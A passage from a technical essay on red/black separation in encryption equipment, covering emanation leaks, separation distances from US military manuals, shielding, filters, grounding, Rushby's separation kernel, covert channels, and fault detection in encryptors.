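The signal is very noisy, and it disappears whenever the radio stops transmitting. Researchers compensate by recording the same encryption many times. In *Virtual Triggering* (2022), the device repeats the encryption with the same key and plaintext, and the researchers average the recordings. An attacker outside the laboratory might not be able to arrange this. *Multi-Screaming-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports that the leak appears at several frequencies around that of the radio, and examines how much combining them improves an attack. A filter or receiver tuned to only one of these frequencies would miss part of the leak.

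The Bluetooth chip leaked because its processor and radio were next to each other. Both worked correctly, and there was no faulty wire or error in the cipher. NSTISSC recommends at least three meters between most red processors and any radio transmitter, but on a mixed-signal chip the distance is at most a few millimeters. The same trend toward integration affects other chips. An interface that drives a fast signal off the chip is also an amplifier, so noise from a nearby red circuit could in principle leave the chip with that signal, though the 2018 result does not show that the noise would be readable.

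### How many people were listening

Anderson objects that from the 1960s NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding equipment, and that after the Cold War people began to realize that "there had usually been nobody listening." Attacks on emanations were rare except against valuable targets that an opponent could get very close to, such as embassies. Even the NSA seems to have used them sparingly in later years. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, its main targets were the United Nations missions in New York of the few countries whose computers it could not infect with malware.

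This objection is partly right, and Boak had conceded much of it by 1973. He thought that very few American installations were probably under attack, and that any success the enemy had was fragmentary and expensive. Stealing keys, recruiting insiders and listening to unencrypted traffic were all cheaper. But he expected enemies to turn to emanations as the United States closed these easier routes, so the rarity of attacks in one decade was a poor guide to the next. It is also hard to know how many attacks would have happened without the shielding, since a spy has no reason to try to intercept emanations from a building that does not leak them.

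Eavesdroppers exploited stray emissions in practice. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital about a hundred feet from his cipher center. It was gone the next day. The hospital roof held many television antennas pointing at Tokyo and one pointing at the cipher center. In Moscow, searchers found a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the US embassy's communications area. Anderson writes that the Russians became very good at exploiting stray emissions and used them against both the Americans and the British, who at one point fell back on manual one-time pads for traffic classified Secret and above. Such emissions helped Soviet eavesdroppers read the British embassy's enciphered traffic in Moscow.

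The objection is thus a good argument against giving every office on a guarded base the same shielding as an embassy, but it is much weaker where the attacker is already close. An embassy in Moscow could not move away from its neighbors, and a company or state that wanted to defeat a control on its own AI chips could put an antenna or probe against the chip package.

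## Distance, shielding, filters and separate power

In the earlier example, a red wire put a pulse of 16.5 millivolts on its black neighbor. Suppose a designer wants to bring that pulse down to one microvolt, which is 16,500 times smaller. Engineers express such reductions in decibels (dB). A voltage that falls by a factor of r falls by

20 log₁₀ r

decibels, so a factor of 10 is 20 dB, a factor of 100 is 40 dB, and a factor of 16,500 is about 84 dB. When a signal has to get past several obstacles one after another, the factors multiply and the decibels add.

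A designer can rarely count on 84 dB from a single measure. The Department of Defense lists six techniques for red/black installations: grounding, bonding (joining metal parts so that current flows easily between them), shielding, physical separation, physical protection, and filtering with isolation. It expects every installation to use all six to some degree.

### Distance

Within about a sixth of a wavelength of a small source, the field can fall with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance can weaken the field by 18 dB. Farther out, where the field travels as a radio wave, doubling the distance weakens it by only 6 dB. At 320 MHz the change comes at about 15 centimeters, so the first few centimeters of separation help most. Cables that run side by side are worse than small sources because the coupling builds up along their whole length. Two cables that cross at right angles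 are close at only one point, and the magnetic field of one drives almost no current along the other.

The US Department of Defense's 1987 red/black handbook, *MIL-HDBK-232A*, sets different separation distances for low-level signals (roughly 6 volts or less) and high-level signals. It also distinguishes equipment that has passed a TEMPEST test from equipment that has not. US defense inspectors now use the *Traditional Security Checklist*, and its December 4, 2025 release keeps the handbook's figures for cables.

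| Red and black items to keep apart | Minimum distance | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, low-level equipment | 50 mm | 1987 handbook |
| Untested, high-level equipment | 1.8 m, with the encryptor halfway | 1987 handbook |
| Black equipment inside a red area | 0.9 m if low-level; 1.8 m if high-level or used for voice | 1987 handbook |
| Cables crossing at right angles | 25 mm | 1987 handbook |
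| Other cables | 5 cm | 1987 handbook and 2025 checklist |
| Cables parallel for more than 30 m | 15 cm | 1987 handbook and 2025 checklist |
| Red equipment and black lines that leave the inspectable space | 30 cm | 2025 checklist |
| Red equipment and black lines or equipment connected to a radio transmitter | 1 m | 2025 checklist |

The inspectable space is the volume around the equipment in which eavesdropping is impractical, or in which the owner has the legal authority to find and remove a listening device. The cable distances in the checklist apply to black lines that leave this space, carry power, or connect to a radio transmitter or digital switch. No distance is required if metal conduit separates the cables. The checklist's minimums apply even to units in the field, and a TEMPEST specialist can require more, so some of the older figures may remain as local requirements.

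According to the Department of Defense, voice equipment in a red area gets the larger separation distance whatever its voltage. This is presumably because an analog voice circuit passes on any faint signal it picks up, whereas a disturbance too small to change a bit has no effect on a digital circuit.

The US Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) specifies how far other measures can reduce the required distance. Where it requires half a meter between a red machine and a black wire, 15 centimeters is enough if the black wire has an isolator or a suitable filter, and 5 centimeters if the wire is shielded. Turning two machines so that their longest internal wires are no longer parallel halves the required distance between them. The requirement often disappears if the black lines are optical fiber or run for more than one or two kilometers before leaving the inspectable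 space.

These round numbers are conventions, not calculated for a particular machine. The 5-centimeter cable spacing has not changed since 1987, although signal edges are now much faster and couple more strongly across the same gap. The spacing probably works because shields and lower voltages now provide much of the protection.

Distance also may not be enough if both devices touch the same piece of metal. If a red computer and a black telephone stand on the same steel desk, the desk can carry emanations from one to the other, so the Air Force forbids the arrangement. It also notes that people rearrange offices and forget the rules. The parts inside an encryptor are fixed in place, but there isn't room to put them half a meter apart.

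### Shielding

A metal wall reflects much of a changing field at its surface and absorbs part of the rest. In copper at 320 MHz, the field loses about 8.7 dB every 3.7 micrometers. The copper layer on an ordinary circuit board is about 35 micrometers thick, so absorption alone would give more than 80 dB. But at 60 hertz, the same 8.7 dB loss would take 8.5 millimeters of copper, so a thin copper wall blocks very little of a slow magnetic field. Iron blocks more, and the US Air Force asks for iron pipe around cables that carry high-level signals.

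The weak points of a good wall are its openings. Currents in the metal have to flow around a gap, and this makes the gap radiate like an antenna. The length of the gap matters much more than its width. A common approximation for the shielding that remains when a wall has a slot of length L, at wavelength λ, is

20 log₁₀(λ / 2L) decibels.

At 320 MHz the wavelength is 94 centimeters, so a slot 10 centimeters long reduces a wall's shielding from 80 dB to about 13 dB, even if the slot is too narrow to admit a sheet of paper. To keep 40 dB, the designer could allow no gap longer than about 5 millimeters.

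This makes an ordinary lid a problem, because the metal bows slightly between screws and each stretch without firm contact acts as a slot. By the same formula, screws 5 centimeters apart would leave only about 20 dB of shielding. The usual remedies, according to Gabrielson, are tongue-and-groove edges, stiffer covers, and gaskets of knitted wire or springy metal fingers. Overtightening the screws can crush a gasket and greatly reduce its shielding, and the metal fingers often break. Conductive coatings on plastic cases can also deteriorate badly in heat and humidity.

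Shielding needs some openings to let heat out. A deep, narrow hole leaks less than a shallow one. A round tube much narrower than the wavelength weakens a field by about 32 dB for every diameter of its length, so a 5-millimeter hole through a 10-millimeter plate gives about 64 dB. A panel of such tubes lets air through. An optical fiber can also run through one without weakening the shielding, but a wire would carry the signal through with it.

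For whole rooms, the Air Force standard is 50 dB of shielding, which weakens a field by a factor of about 300. A new room has to provide another 10 dB because shields get worse with age. Staff inspect the room every year for rust, cracks, loose screws and tarnished door edges, and testers measure the shielding again every three years. The Air Force does not allow encryptors in such a room. It gives no reason, but an encryptor inside would need a black line running out past all the red machines, and that line could pick up their emanations.

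Good shielding is also easy to undo for convenience. In 1987 the Department of Defense warned that technicians commonly installed groups of disk drives by removing the sides of the cabinets and bolting the frames together, which removed the shielding.

Authorities differ on whether red and black machines can share a rack. Gabrielson thinks they cannot, because a rack contains too many grounds, power cables and control lines. The Department of the Navy's *Shipboard RED/BLACK Installation Publication* (2001) allows machines other than radio transmitters to share one if each keeps its original metal case and a TEMPEST specialist approves the shielding between them. Before 1997 the Navy had allowed even transmitters, and it told inspectors not to report installations that met the old rules. The difference probably has more to do with the lack of space on ships than with any disagreement about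 physics.

### Filters and isolators

Every wire that passes through a shield creates an opening that a gasket cannot close. The usual remedy is a low-pass filter where the wire enters, typically a coil in series with the wire and a capacitor from the wire to ground. The coil impedes high-frequency leakage and the capacitor diverts it to ground, while slower signals pass along the wire.

Filters cut off gradually. In an example from the US Air Force, a 100 dB filter passes voice frequencies up to 4,000 hertz but reaches its full 100 dB only at 40,000 hertz, so it would only partly block a leak at 8,000 hertz. A filter also has to leave the wire's own signal intact. If the black wire in the example carries slow teletypewriter traffic, a filter can remove nearly all of a one-nanosecond pulse. But if it carries data as fast as the red wire does, the leak and the signal occupy the same frequencies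 and no filter can separate them.

The position of a filter matters as much as its rating. If the wire on the clean side runs past a red machine, it picks up emanations again. The Air Force therefore places power filters outside the zone in which the red equipment's emanations are readable, or shields the incoming wire up to the edge of that zone. It prefers a separate filter for each machine to one large filter for a building, because each filter can then suit its machine. Adding a second filter to a machine that already has one may not help, because the two can interact and filter less than expected.

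An optical isolator blocks steady currents and ground loops very well because no metal path connects its two sides, but it blocks fast edges much less well. The gap between the sides has a capacitance, typically about half a picofarad, which is five times the capacitance between the two wires in the example. A 3.3-volt edge lasting one nanosecond could therefore put about 80 millivolts on the far side.

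Optical fiber solves this by putting meters between the sender and the receiver. The fiber does not radiate or pick up signals. The Air Force adds that a stray signal at the sending end is usually too weak to make the receiver mistake a 0 for a 1, so the receiver puts out clean bits. This is mostly right, but the timing of the bits may still leak the stray signal. If the black signal also rises by 3.3 volts in a nanosecond, a stray 16.5 millivolts makes it cross the halfway mark about 5 picoseconds early or late, and the light pulse shifts with it. A designer can remove the shift by using a clean clock on the black side to time each outgoing bit.

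The Air Force says that a switch or other device connected to both red and black circuits should provide 100 dB of isolation between its ports at voice frequencies, 80 dB for video signals up to 5 MHz, and 60 dB for digital signals between one and ten times their data rate. The two wires in the example fall short of the digital figure, since a drop from 3.3 volts to 16.5 millivolts is only 46 dB. A device that just met the 60 dB figure would still put 3.3 millivolts on the black side. That is far above the one-microvolt target, so filters or distance would have to provide the remaining reduction.

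### Grounding

A filter sends the leaked signal into the ground, and the current then has to return to its source. The US Air Force explicitly corrects the common belief that the earth absorbs unwanted signals. On its way back, the current may circulate through several branches of the ground system, and it can radiate from them or get onto an unprotected wire that leaves the building.

Some installations have a "black signal ground", which serves the filters and cable shields on black lines. Despite its name, it carries compromising emanations, because those filters and shields collect whatever has leaked from the red side. The Air Force requires the same protection for it as for the red ground and forbids connecting black equipment to it.

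Two circuits with separate signal wires and separate power supplies are still electrically connected if they share a return path. In the earlier calculation, one centimeter of shared ground wire added 100 millivolts, six times the pulse that crossed between the neighboring wires. A designer who reduced the coupling between those wires by 84 dB but kept the shared ground wire would still have 100 millivolts on the black circuit, and would need another 100 dB of reduction to bring it down to a microvolt.

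Giving each side its own return and connecting the two at a single point works well at low frequencies, because nothing then drives current from one side to the other. It fails at high frequencies because stray capacitance completes the circuit elsewhere and the long wires to the common point conduct poorly. Thicker wire hardly helps, since high-frequency current flows near the surface. By the Air Force's figures, replacing one standard size of copper wire with a thicker one reduces resistance at 1 MHz only from 0.032 to 0.025 ohms per meter. Newer buildings instead use a broad conducting grid, with connections no longer than a twentieth of a wavelength, which is less than 5 centimeters at 320 MHz.

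A red/black system must also have a safety ground, the green wire that connects the metal cases of electrical equipment so that a fault does not electrocute anyone. The designer cannot remove it, so the best they can do is keep signals off it and avoid sharing one green wire among several machines.

### Separate power

If a red machine and a black machine plug into the same power circuit, noise from the red machine can reach the black one and leave the building on the black machine's signal lines. The US Air Force therefore runs a separate circuit from the breaker box to ordinary red equipment. TEMPEST-certified machines, and usually encryptors, go on the black circuit because their built-in filters are adequate.

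Where red machines lack such filters, the Department of Defense recommends powering them from a filtered panel and keeping black machines off it. The filter sits between the panel and the outside, so it doesn't stop noise passing between two machines on the same panel. The handbook's alternative is a motor that drives a generator, which transfers energy as rotation. This can still leak if the motor and generator share a metal shaft or housing.

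An isolation transformer passes power through a magnetic field, with no wire between its input and output. Grounded metal foils can reduce the capacitance between its two closely spaced coils, and the Air Force considers a transformer with three sets of foils very effective. But some transformers connect the ground and neutral wires of the two sides, which defeats the isolation. Battery-backed supplies vary even more. Large ones that convert the incoming current to direct current and back should isolate well, and the Department of the Navy lets red equipment on such a supply share a power panel with radio transmitters. Most small ones have little effect on compromising emanations, and the Air Force reports that a few amplify them.

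All of these devices have to deliver power, so slow signals can still leak through them. A power-line filter must pass the supply frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. If a machine runs under heavy load for a tenth of a second and then idles for a tenth, its current rises and falls with the load, and the filter passes that change along with the power. The NSA's rotor machines leaked in this way. A filter that blocked fast noise would not have hidden how many rotors were moving if they stepped only a few times a second.

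Hiding slow changes in power draw requires stored energy. If the machine draws an extra 100 watts for one second, a device between it and the power line has to supply 100 joules to hide the rise. A battery or a heavy flywheel can do this, but the capacitor in an ordinary power filter holds far less than one joule. Alternatively, the machine can draw constant power, which wastes energy when its workload is light.

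The Air Force normally drops its requirements for power lines if they join a supply of at least 10,000 volts, with an average load above 100,000 volt-amperes, before leaving the inspectable space. This is probably because one machine's power variations are hard to detect among those of many others. That reasoning does not fit large AI installations well. The accelerators in two NVL72 racks can draw about 173,000 watts, so they could exceed the load threshold by themselves. If they all worked on one job, their variations would add up rather than mask one another.

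The same division continues inside an encryptor, which needs both red and black power. Gabrielson describes boxes in which metal partitions separate three groups of circuits (red, black and key-handling), and the power system is also partitioned or otherwise isolated. A designer can give each side its own converter, which turns the incoming supply into the steady voltage the chips need. With good filters, separate converters keep most fast noise on one side from reaching the other. But if both converters draw on the same input, the total current still varies with the work on the red side. Supplies shared within one chip are even harder to divide.

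### Dividing up 84 decibels

The designer can combine three measures to reduce the 16.5 millivolts on the black wire. Moving the wires apart until the capacitance between them falls to a sixteenth of its original value cuts the voltage by 24 dB, to about 1 millivolt. Adding a grounded metal partition that provides 40 dB of attenuation lowers it to about 10 microvolts, and a 20 dB filter on the black wire lowers it to about 1 microvolt. The total reduction is 84 dB, and none of the three reductions is hard to achieve.

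The designer could also reduce the leak at its source. Either slowing the red edge from one nanosecond to ten or cutting the red voltage to a tenth would reduce the leak by 20 dB and could replace the filter. The Air Force makes low-level signaling a general requirement because its separation distances depend on it. Gabrielson recommends combining these measures with shielding from the start, since adding metal to a finished design is inefficient and very costly.

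Decibel ratings add up only for obstacles on the same path. Suppose a second path, through the power supply, puts 100 microvolts on the black wire. Improving the partition from 40 to 60 dB would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the remaining leak bypasses the partition. The overall protection is close to that of the least protected path, and a designer who has missed a path has no figure for how much it leaks. Distances, shields and filters are therefore less useful than their ratings indicate until somebody has measured the finished machine.

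A one-microvolt signal is also not obviously safe. It is about 30 times smaller than the minimum noise of 0.03 millivolts over a bandwidth of 1 GHz, so its power is about 900 times smaller. An eavesdropper could reduce the noise to the signal's level by averaging 900 recordings of the same signal. If a machine repeats the same operation with the same key a million times a second, collecting those recordings takes less than a millisecond.

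### Testing and zones

The US Air Force distinguishes several kinds of test. In a laboratory test, engineers put the machine in a room shielded from outside signals and determine exactly which of its emissions are compromising. They usually apply the results to every installation of that machine. This is convenient but somewhat optimistic, because Boak observed that five copies of one machine could radiate differently. In a facility test, engineers look for readable emissions beyond the inspectable space of a real building. The result reflects the actual wiring but is valid only until somebody moves the equipment.

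Zone tests take less work. One team measures how much a building and the space around it weaken signals, and a laboratory measures how far away a machine's emissions can be read. The Air Force then uses the two results to match machines to buildings. It estimates that a personal computer takes one or two days to test, and that a team of three needs one to one and a half days to test a building.

If nobody has measured a building, its zone depends on its inspectable space. Zone A has less than 20 meters, Zone B has 20 to 100 meters, and Zone C has more than 100 meters. Equipment is rated by the maximum distance at which its emissions are readable, with Zone A for up to 1 meter and Zone B for between 1 and 20 meters. By default, encryptors are rated Zone A, most displays Zone B, desktop computers Zone C, and laptops Zone D.

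A display in Zone B could thus be readable from 18 meters away. If the owner controls only 15 meters around the building, an eavesdropper could stand outside that area and read it. The Air Force warns of possible hazards in this combination. It requires a meter between red and black equipment, compared with half a meter for Zone A machines in the same building. It also requires separate, filtered power for the red machines unless the power lines qualify for an exemption. Test results take precedence over these rules and all other guidance.

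Certified equipment avoids much of this work, but the Air Force estimated that it costs two to five times as much as an ordinary machine and about ten times as much to maintain. Any modification voids the certification. This includes replacing a critical part with an ordinary one, because the original part may have been what kept emissions low.

Zones offer little protection against an eavesdropper who owns the machine, because the owner can get close enough to pick up even emissions that can only be read within one meter.

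### Limits that outsiders cannot check

Published manuals give distances, the 50 dB figure for shielded rooms and the isolation required between ports, but not the strength at which an emission fails the test. The reference list in the Department of Defense's 1987 handbook marks the laboratory test requirements for compromising emanations and the guide to shielded enclosures as Confidential. The two instructions on choosing countermeasures for buildings are Secret. The Air Force's public manual from 2001 requires certified equipment to meet "Level I" of a later test standard, but does not give the limits in volts or field strengths.

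A plausible reason for this secrecy is that a published limit would let an eavesdropper work out how sensitive a receiver must be to read a machine that only just passed. But the secrecy also means that an outsider can measure the distance between two cables, or even the emissions of a certified machine, and still not know whether the machine meets the standard, so the buyer has to trust the certificate.

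An American base can reasonably rely on an American certificate. If the United States and China both had to rely on the same controller, neither could accept a pass mark that only the other was allowed to see. They would have to agree on their own limits and publish the test method, so that each side could repeat the measurements on samples it chose.

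## The cipher as the only permitted crossing

Distance, shielding and filters deal with unintended paths from red to black. An encryptor also needs one intended path, through the cipher, and its designers have to make sure that no plaintext gets out that way, even if software misbehaves or a component fails.

### Inside the encryptor

A designer can build an encryptor in three parts. The red processor faces the protected network and handles plaintext. The black processor faces the outside line and handles ciphertext and outer addresses. The cryptographic unit sits between them, holds the keys, and enciphers and deciphers the data.

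Suppose the headquarters now sends its order to the air base as a packet over a network. The red processor receives the packet, checks that it arrived intact and looks up which key to use for the air base. The cryptographic unit chooses a new starting value and enciphers the packet. It adds a serial number and a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value computed from the packet, the serial number and a secret key. The black processor puts an outer address on the result and sends it when the line is free.

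At the air base, the black processor removes the outer address and passes the rest to the cryptographic unit. The unit recomputes the MAC and discards the packet if the two values differ, or if it has already accepted a packet with that serial number. Otherwise it decrypts the packet, and the red processor delivers the order.

Some packets cannot go through the cipher. Routers send short test messages, called pings, to find out whether a machine is reachable, but they have no key to encrypt them. *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* (Weissman and Levin, 2011) describes an encryptor whose first version did not handle pings. The only obvious remedy was to let a secret computer send unencrypted replies to an unclassified router. Instead, the developers had the black side answer the router's pings with a standard reply and the red side answer pings from the secret computer,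 so neither kind had to cross.

Some real encryptors have no separate cryptographic unit. The KG-84 has shielded red and black compartments, each with its own power supply, control and input/output circuits. A third compartment holds a bridge between them. According to Crypto Museum's *KG-84*, the enciphering circuits are on the red side. Weissman and Levin's gateway also enciphers on the red side, then places the result in a buffer on the black side. An error in the red software could therefore put plaintext in that buffer. A separate cryptographic unit prevents this because the red processor has no connection to the buffer.

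### If an attacker controls the black processor

The black processor may need a lot of software to handle network protocols, and it receives packets from strangers. An attacker who takes it over through a bug gets the ciphertext, the outer addresses, and the length and timing of each packet, but no plaintext. An eavesdropper on the line could already record all of this. The owner can therefore run ordinary, complicated network software on the black side without proving it free of bugs.

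This works only if the black processor cannot influence the cipher. Suppose it could choose the starting values. It could then make the cryptographic unit use the same keystream k for two packets p₁ and p₂, and combine the two ciphertexts:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

Combining two ciphertexts made with the same keystream cancels the keystream and leaves two ordinary texts combined, which an analyst can often separate. The NSA was worried enough about this that it designed the KW-26, a teletypewriter encryptor of the 1950s, to generate 32 times as much key as it needed and discard the rest. Boak's *Fifth Lecture* (1973) explains that if someone used the same key card twice, only one character in 32 would be exposed. In a three-part encryptor, the cryptographic unit should produce the starting values itself. It also has to handle malformed packets from the black processor safely,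 since a bug in the unit could give the attacker the keys.

An attacker who controls the black processor can still drop, delay or resend packets. Without a MAC, the attacker could also alter them, because flipping a ciphertext bit flips the plaintext bit at the same position. In ASCII, the digit 9 is 00111001 and the digit 5 is 00110101. If the order gives a time of 0900 and the attacker knows where the 9 is, flipping two bits changes the time to 0500. The MAC exposes this change, and the serial number exposes a repeated packet. Neither ensures that packets are delivered. The headquarters may notice that no acknowledgment has come back, but the attacker can cut off communication for as long as they control the processor.

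A malicious computer on the red side could also signal to the black processor through packet lengths, which encryption does not normally hide. If the red computer can choose among 1,024 lengths, each packet carries 10 bits, and 100 packets a second carry 1,000 bits a second past the cipher. Weissman and Levin's gateway makes all messages the same length and sends extra messages at random to obscure the timing of the real ones. They cite older guidance that allows covert channels below 10 bits per second if they use stored data, such as a message's length. That limit may be reasonable for long documents, but a key is short enough to leak quickly even through such a slow channel, as in the earlier example of the "ready" line.

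### Rushby's four boxes

In the early 1980s, the usual plan for a secure computer was a security kernel, a small core program that enforced one rule on all other programs. In military systems, that rule let information flow from less secret places to more secret ones but never back. An encryptor breaks this rule with every packet it sends, because it takes in secrets and puts out data that anyone may see.

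The computer scientist John Rushby thought the problem was the rule that information must never flow from a more classified system to a less classified one. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages in both directions between two such systems. A security officer had to approve each message going to the less classified side. The Guard's kernel blocked all flow in that direction, so its builders had to add "trusted processes" with permission to break the rule. Messages in the more dangerous direction therefore depended on these exceptions, and verifying them took far more effort than planned.

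Rushby proposed starting from the wiring instead, using an encryptor as his example. The red processor, the black processor and the cryptographic unit each go in a separate box. A fourth box holds a censor, which checks the few unencrypted headers that the two processors need to exchange. Wires connect red to the cryptographic unit, the cryptographic unit to black, red to the censor, and the censor to black. If an inspector confirms that there are no other wires, everything that gets from red to black has gone through the cipher or the censor.

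The inspector still has to check that the cryptographic unit enciphers and that the censor blocks what it should. But the red and black processors, which contain most of the software, need no such check. Even a malicious program in the red processor would have only the two permitted routes. Rushby treated the cryptographic unit as trusted hardware, so the censor's program was the only software that needed verifying. Rushby and Randell (1983) later used the term separation for keeping the parts apart and mediation for controlling what passes between them. They considered it a weakness of many earlier designs that a single kernel did both.

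### A kernel that imitates separate boxes

Four computers usually cost more than one, so Rushby expected most designers to run all four programs on a single processor. A separation kernel makes this possible by giving each program what appears to be its own machine, connected to the others only by the listed wires, and it needs no rule about secrecy.

Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built such a kernel, the Secure User Environment (SUE), for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. Each program had a fixed area of memory and permanent control of its own devices. The SUE excluded direct memory access because a device that reads and writes memory without going through the processor could bypass the processor's memory protection. It did no scheduling, so each program ran until it gave up its turn. The kernel took up about 5,000 words of memory, a small fraction of what an ordinary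 operating system needs.

Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, set out what one would have to prove about a kernel like this. Imagine running the machine twice, with the same black input both times but different red input. The black program should see the same outputs in both runs. If i and j are the complete inputs to the two runs, i_B and j_B are their black parts, and O_B is the sequence of outputs that the black program sees, then

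if i_B = j_B, then O_B(i) ≈ O_B(j).

The same must hold for every other program. The sign ≈ means that the sequences match after removing consecutive repeats. For example, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 both reduce to 1, 2, 3. One sequence may also stop before the other, as long as they agree up to that point. If the property holds, the black program's outputs contain no information about the red input, except possibly through their timing or early stopping.

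Nobody can test every pair of inputs, so the proof goes one step at a time. When the processor carries out an instruction for the red program, the red program's part of the machine must change exactly as it would on a private computer, and the black program's part must not change. Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next instruction. For example, another program's device must not change the red program's state.

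This proves complete isolation, but in a working encryptor the red program has to pass packets to the cipher. Rushby's solution was to cut the permitted connections in the version of the design used for the proof. Two programs on one processor communicate through something they share, such as a memory location X that the red program writes and the cipher program reads. The verifier replaces X with two locations, X₁ for the red program to write and X₂ for the cipher program to read, and does the same for every other permitted connection. If the programs are then completely isolated, the permitted connections were the only ones, because any hidden path would have survived the cuts and made the proof fail.

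The two systems differ only in the names of a few memory locations, so it is hard to see how a hidden path could exist in one and not the other. Rushby acknowledged that some people might still find the proof suspicious, since it concerns a system that nobody will run.

Later researchers applied this general kind of proof to real code. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presents a machine-checked proof of information flow security for the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel. The avionics company Rockwell Collins built the partitioning into the hardware of its AAMP7 processor.

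### What the proof leaves out

Rushby's property excludes timing by design, because removing repeats from the outputs also removes any record of how long each one lasted. In the SUE, a program keeps the processor until it gives up its turn, so a malicious red program could hold it for one millisecond to signal a 0 and two to signal a 1. If the other programs together take half a millisecond per round, a round lasts two milliseconds on average, and a black program with a clock receives about 500 bits a second, ten times the output of the teletypewriter in the earlier example.

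Rushby called such channels a security flaw but thought a simple kernel could not remove them completely. Designers usually added noise to slow the channels. In 1981 Rushby had argued that if programs cannot distinguish a shared machine from separate ones, the shared machine surely "retains all the security properties" of the separate machines. The 1982 proof supports a weaker conclusion, because a program with a clock may well be able to distinguish a shared machine from separate ones.

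The property also permits denial of service, since the black program's outputs may stop early if the red program crashes the machine. For an encryptor this is mostly a reliability problem, but a program that can choose when to crash the machine can also use the crash as a signal.

The proof does not cover physical leakage, because its mathematical model consists only of states, inputs and outputs. A red wire could put a 16.5-millivolt pulse on a black one without changing any state in the model. A kernel with a flawless proof can therefore run on a processor that leaks plaintext through its power supply. Putting the four programs on one processor also gives up the distance, shielding and separate power that four boxes could have had.

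### The header bypass

The censor is necessary because some information has to get from the red side to the black side in readable form. In Rushby's encryptor, the two processors exchange packet headers over a "cleartext bypass", since the black processor could not otherwise tell where to send a packet. The bypass is a second crossing, and a malicious red program could use it to send plaintext disguised as headers. The censor therefore applies rigid checks, such as whether a header has exactly the right format and names an approved destination. These checks limit the leak but cannot stop it, because the choice among legitimate headers also carries information. If there are 16 approved destinations and the red program sends 100 headers a second, it can convey 400 bits a second through its choice of destination alone. Limiting it to two such choices a second would reduce this to 8 bits a second,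 but would also slow communication. Rushby thought that a fairly simple censor could reduce the leak to an acceptable level, which depends on how much information the owner is willing to let out.

### Stopping when something breaks

Rushby assumes that the cryptographic unit works, but hardware fails. Crypto Museum gives the KG-84's mean time between failures as 69,000 hours, or almost eight years. With a thousand in service, one would fail about every three days. Most failures probably only interrupt the traffic, but a few could send out plaintext, so the encryptor has to detect the fault and stop its output.

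The clearest public rules for this are in the General Services Administration's *Federal Standard 1027* (1982). The NSA prepared it for equipment using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published government cipher. In its preferred method, two cipher units encipher the same plaintext and the equipment continuously compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the equipment must raise an alarm and immediately stop sending ciphertext. To clear the alarm, an operator must repeat the checks that could have caused it, and the equipment must pass them.

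A broken comparator could report agreement forever, so the equipment has to test it by causing an error on purpose. It must run this test at least every time an operator loads a key.

The cheaper method uses one cipher unit and tests it with known data. When an operator loads a key, the unit processes a set of known inputs under known keys, chosen to exercise every entry in the cipher's substitution tables. The equipment compares the result with a stored answer. The unit then enciphers a known word under the new key and stores the result as a "checkword". Before each new starting value, it enciphers the word again and checks the result against the checkword. The known-input test comes first because a unit that was already broken when it produced the checkword might make the same mistake every time and pass.

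The standard also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause the equipment to transmit any part of the key or reuse a starting value. It is less strict about plaintext, advising designers to give "special consideration" to undetected failures in the circuits that handle it.

Much less is public about encryptors for classified traffic. Boak's lecture, which was secret when he gave it, describes the alarms of one such machine in some detail. For the KG-84, Crypto Museum identifies the circuit boards and lists a theory textbook and several maintenance manuals by title, but it explains how the device works only with a simplified block diagram. It is not clear from this whether the KG-84 duplicates its cipher circuits.

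### A keystream stuck at zero

The KW-26 combined key and plaintext by exclusive or, as Klein (2003), in *Securing Record Communications*, explains. Suppose that the keystream in a machine of this type sticks at 0. Each output bit is then

c = p ⊕ 0 = p,

so the letter A, 01000001, goes out on the line as 01000001. The sending operator might not notice, because the line is still carrying a normal-looking stream of bits. The receiving station would notice, since its own keystream is working and turns the incoming plaintext into gibberish. It can tell the sender to stop, but by then an eavesdropper may have read part of the message.

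If the machine has two cipher units and only one is stuck, comparing their outputs reveals the fault almost at once. The working unit's keystream is 1 about half the time, and at the first 1 the two outputs differ. The chance of missing the fault for 20 bits is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Until the outputs differ, both units produce the same bits, so everything sent is correctly enciphered. If the machine holds each bit until the comparison is complete, it never sends a wrong bit.

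The comparator's position also matters. If it compares the two keystreams, it will miss a break in the wire that carries the keystream to be combined with the plaintext. Both keystreams are still correct, so the comparator detects no fault while plaintext leaves the machine. Federal Standard 1027 avoids this by duplicating the combining circuits as well and comparing their final outputs.

With a single cipher unit, the checkword test catches a stuck output because a string of zeros will not match the stored checkword. But the test runs only before a new starting value. If the keystream sticks ten seconds before the next test on a line carrying 64,000 bits a second, the machine sends 640,000 bits of plaintext, or 80,000 characters. The General Services Administration conceded that this method does not strictly meet the agency's objective of preventing encryption during a critical failure.

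Comparison won't detect the fault if both units stick at 0 together, perhaps because they share a faulty clock. The checkword test would still catch this at its next run. A designer could also add a circuit that raises an alarm after 64 zeros in a row. At 64,000 bits a second, it would react within a millisecond. A working generator would set it off by chance about once in 18 million years.

The Navy discovered a failure of this kind while testing the KW-37, which broadcast teletypewriter traffic to ships. A ship could not easily report a garbled broadcast, and the transmitter could not stop without losing its place in the keystream. The NSA therefore gave the transmitter three key generators. If one disagreed with the other two, the machine raised an alarm and continued with the keystream that the two shared. Each generator had about 80 circuit boards, and the Navy found that the machine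 kept running with some of them removed. When testers removed the same boards from two generators, those two produced identical wrong keystreams, so the machine used their output and reported the only good generator as broken. The NSA added interlocks that kept the machine from running with boards missing.

Majority voting relies on faults being independent, and those of two generators missing the same boards are not. Two identical chips with a design error would also give the same wrong answer. Testing against an independently computed answer can expose such an error, but only if the test triggers it.

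### Erasing the keys

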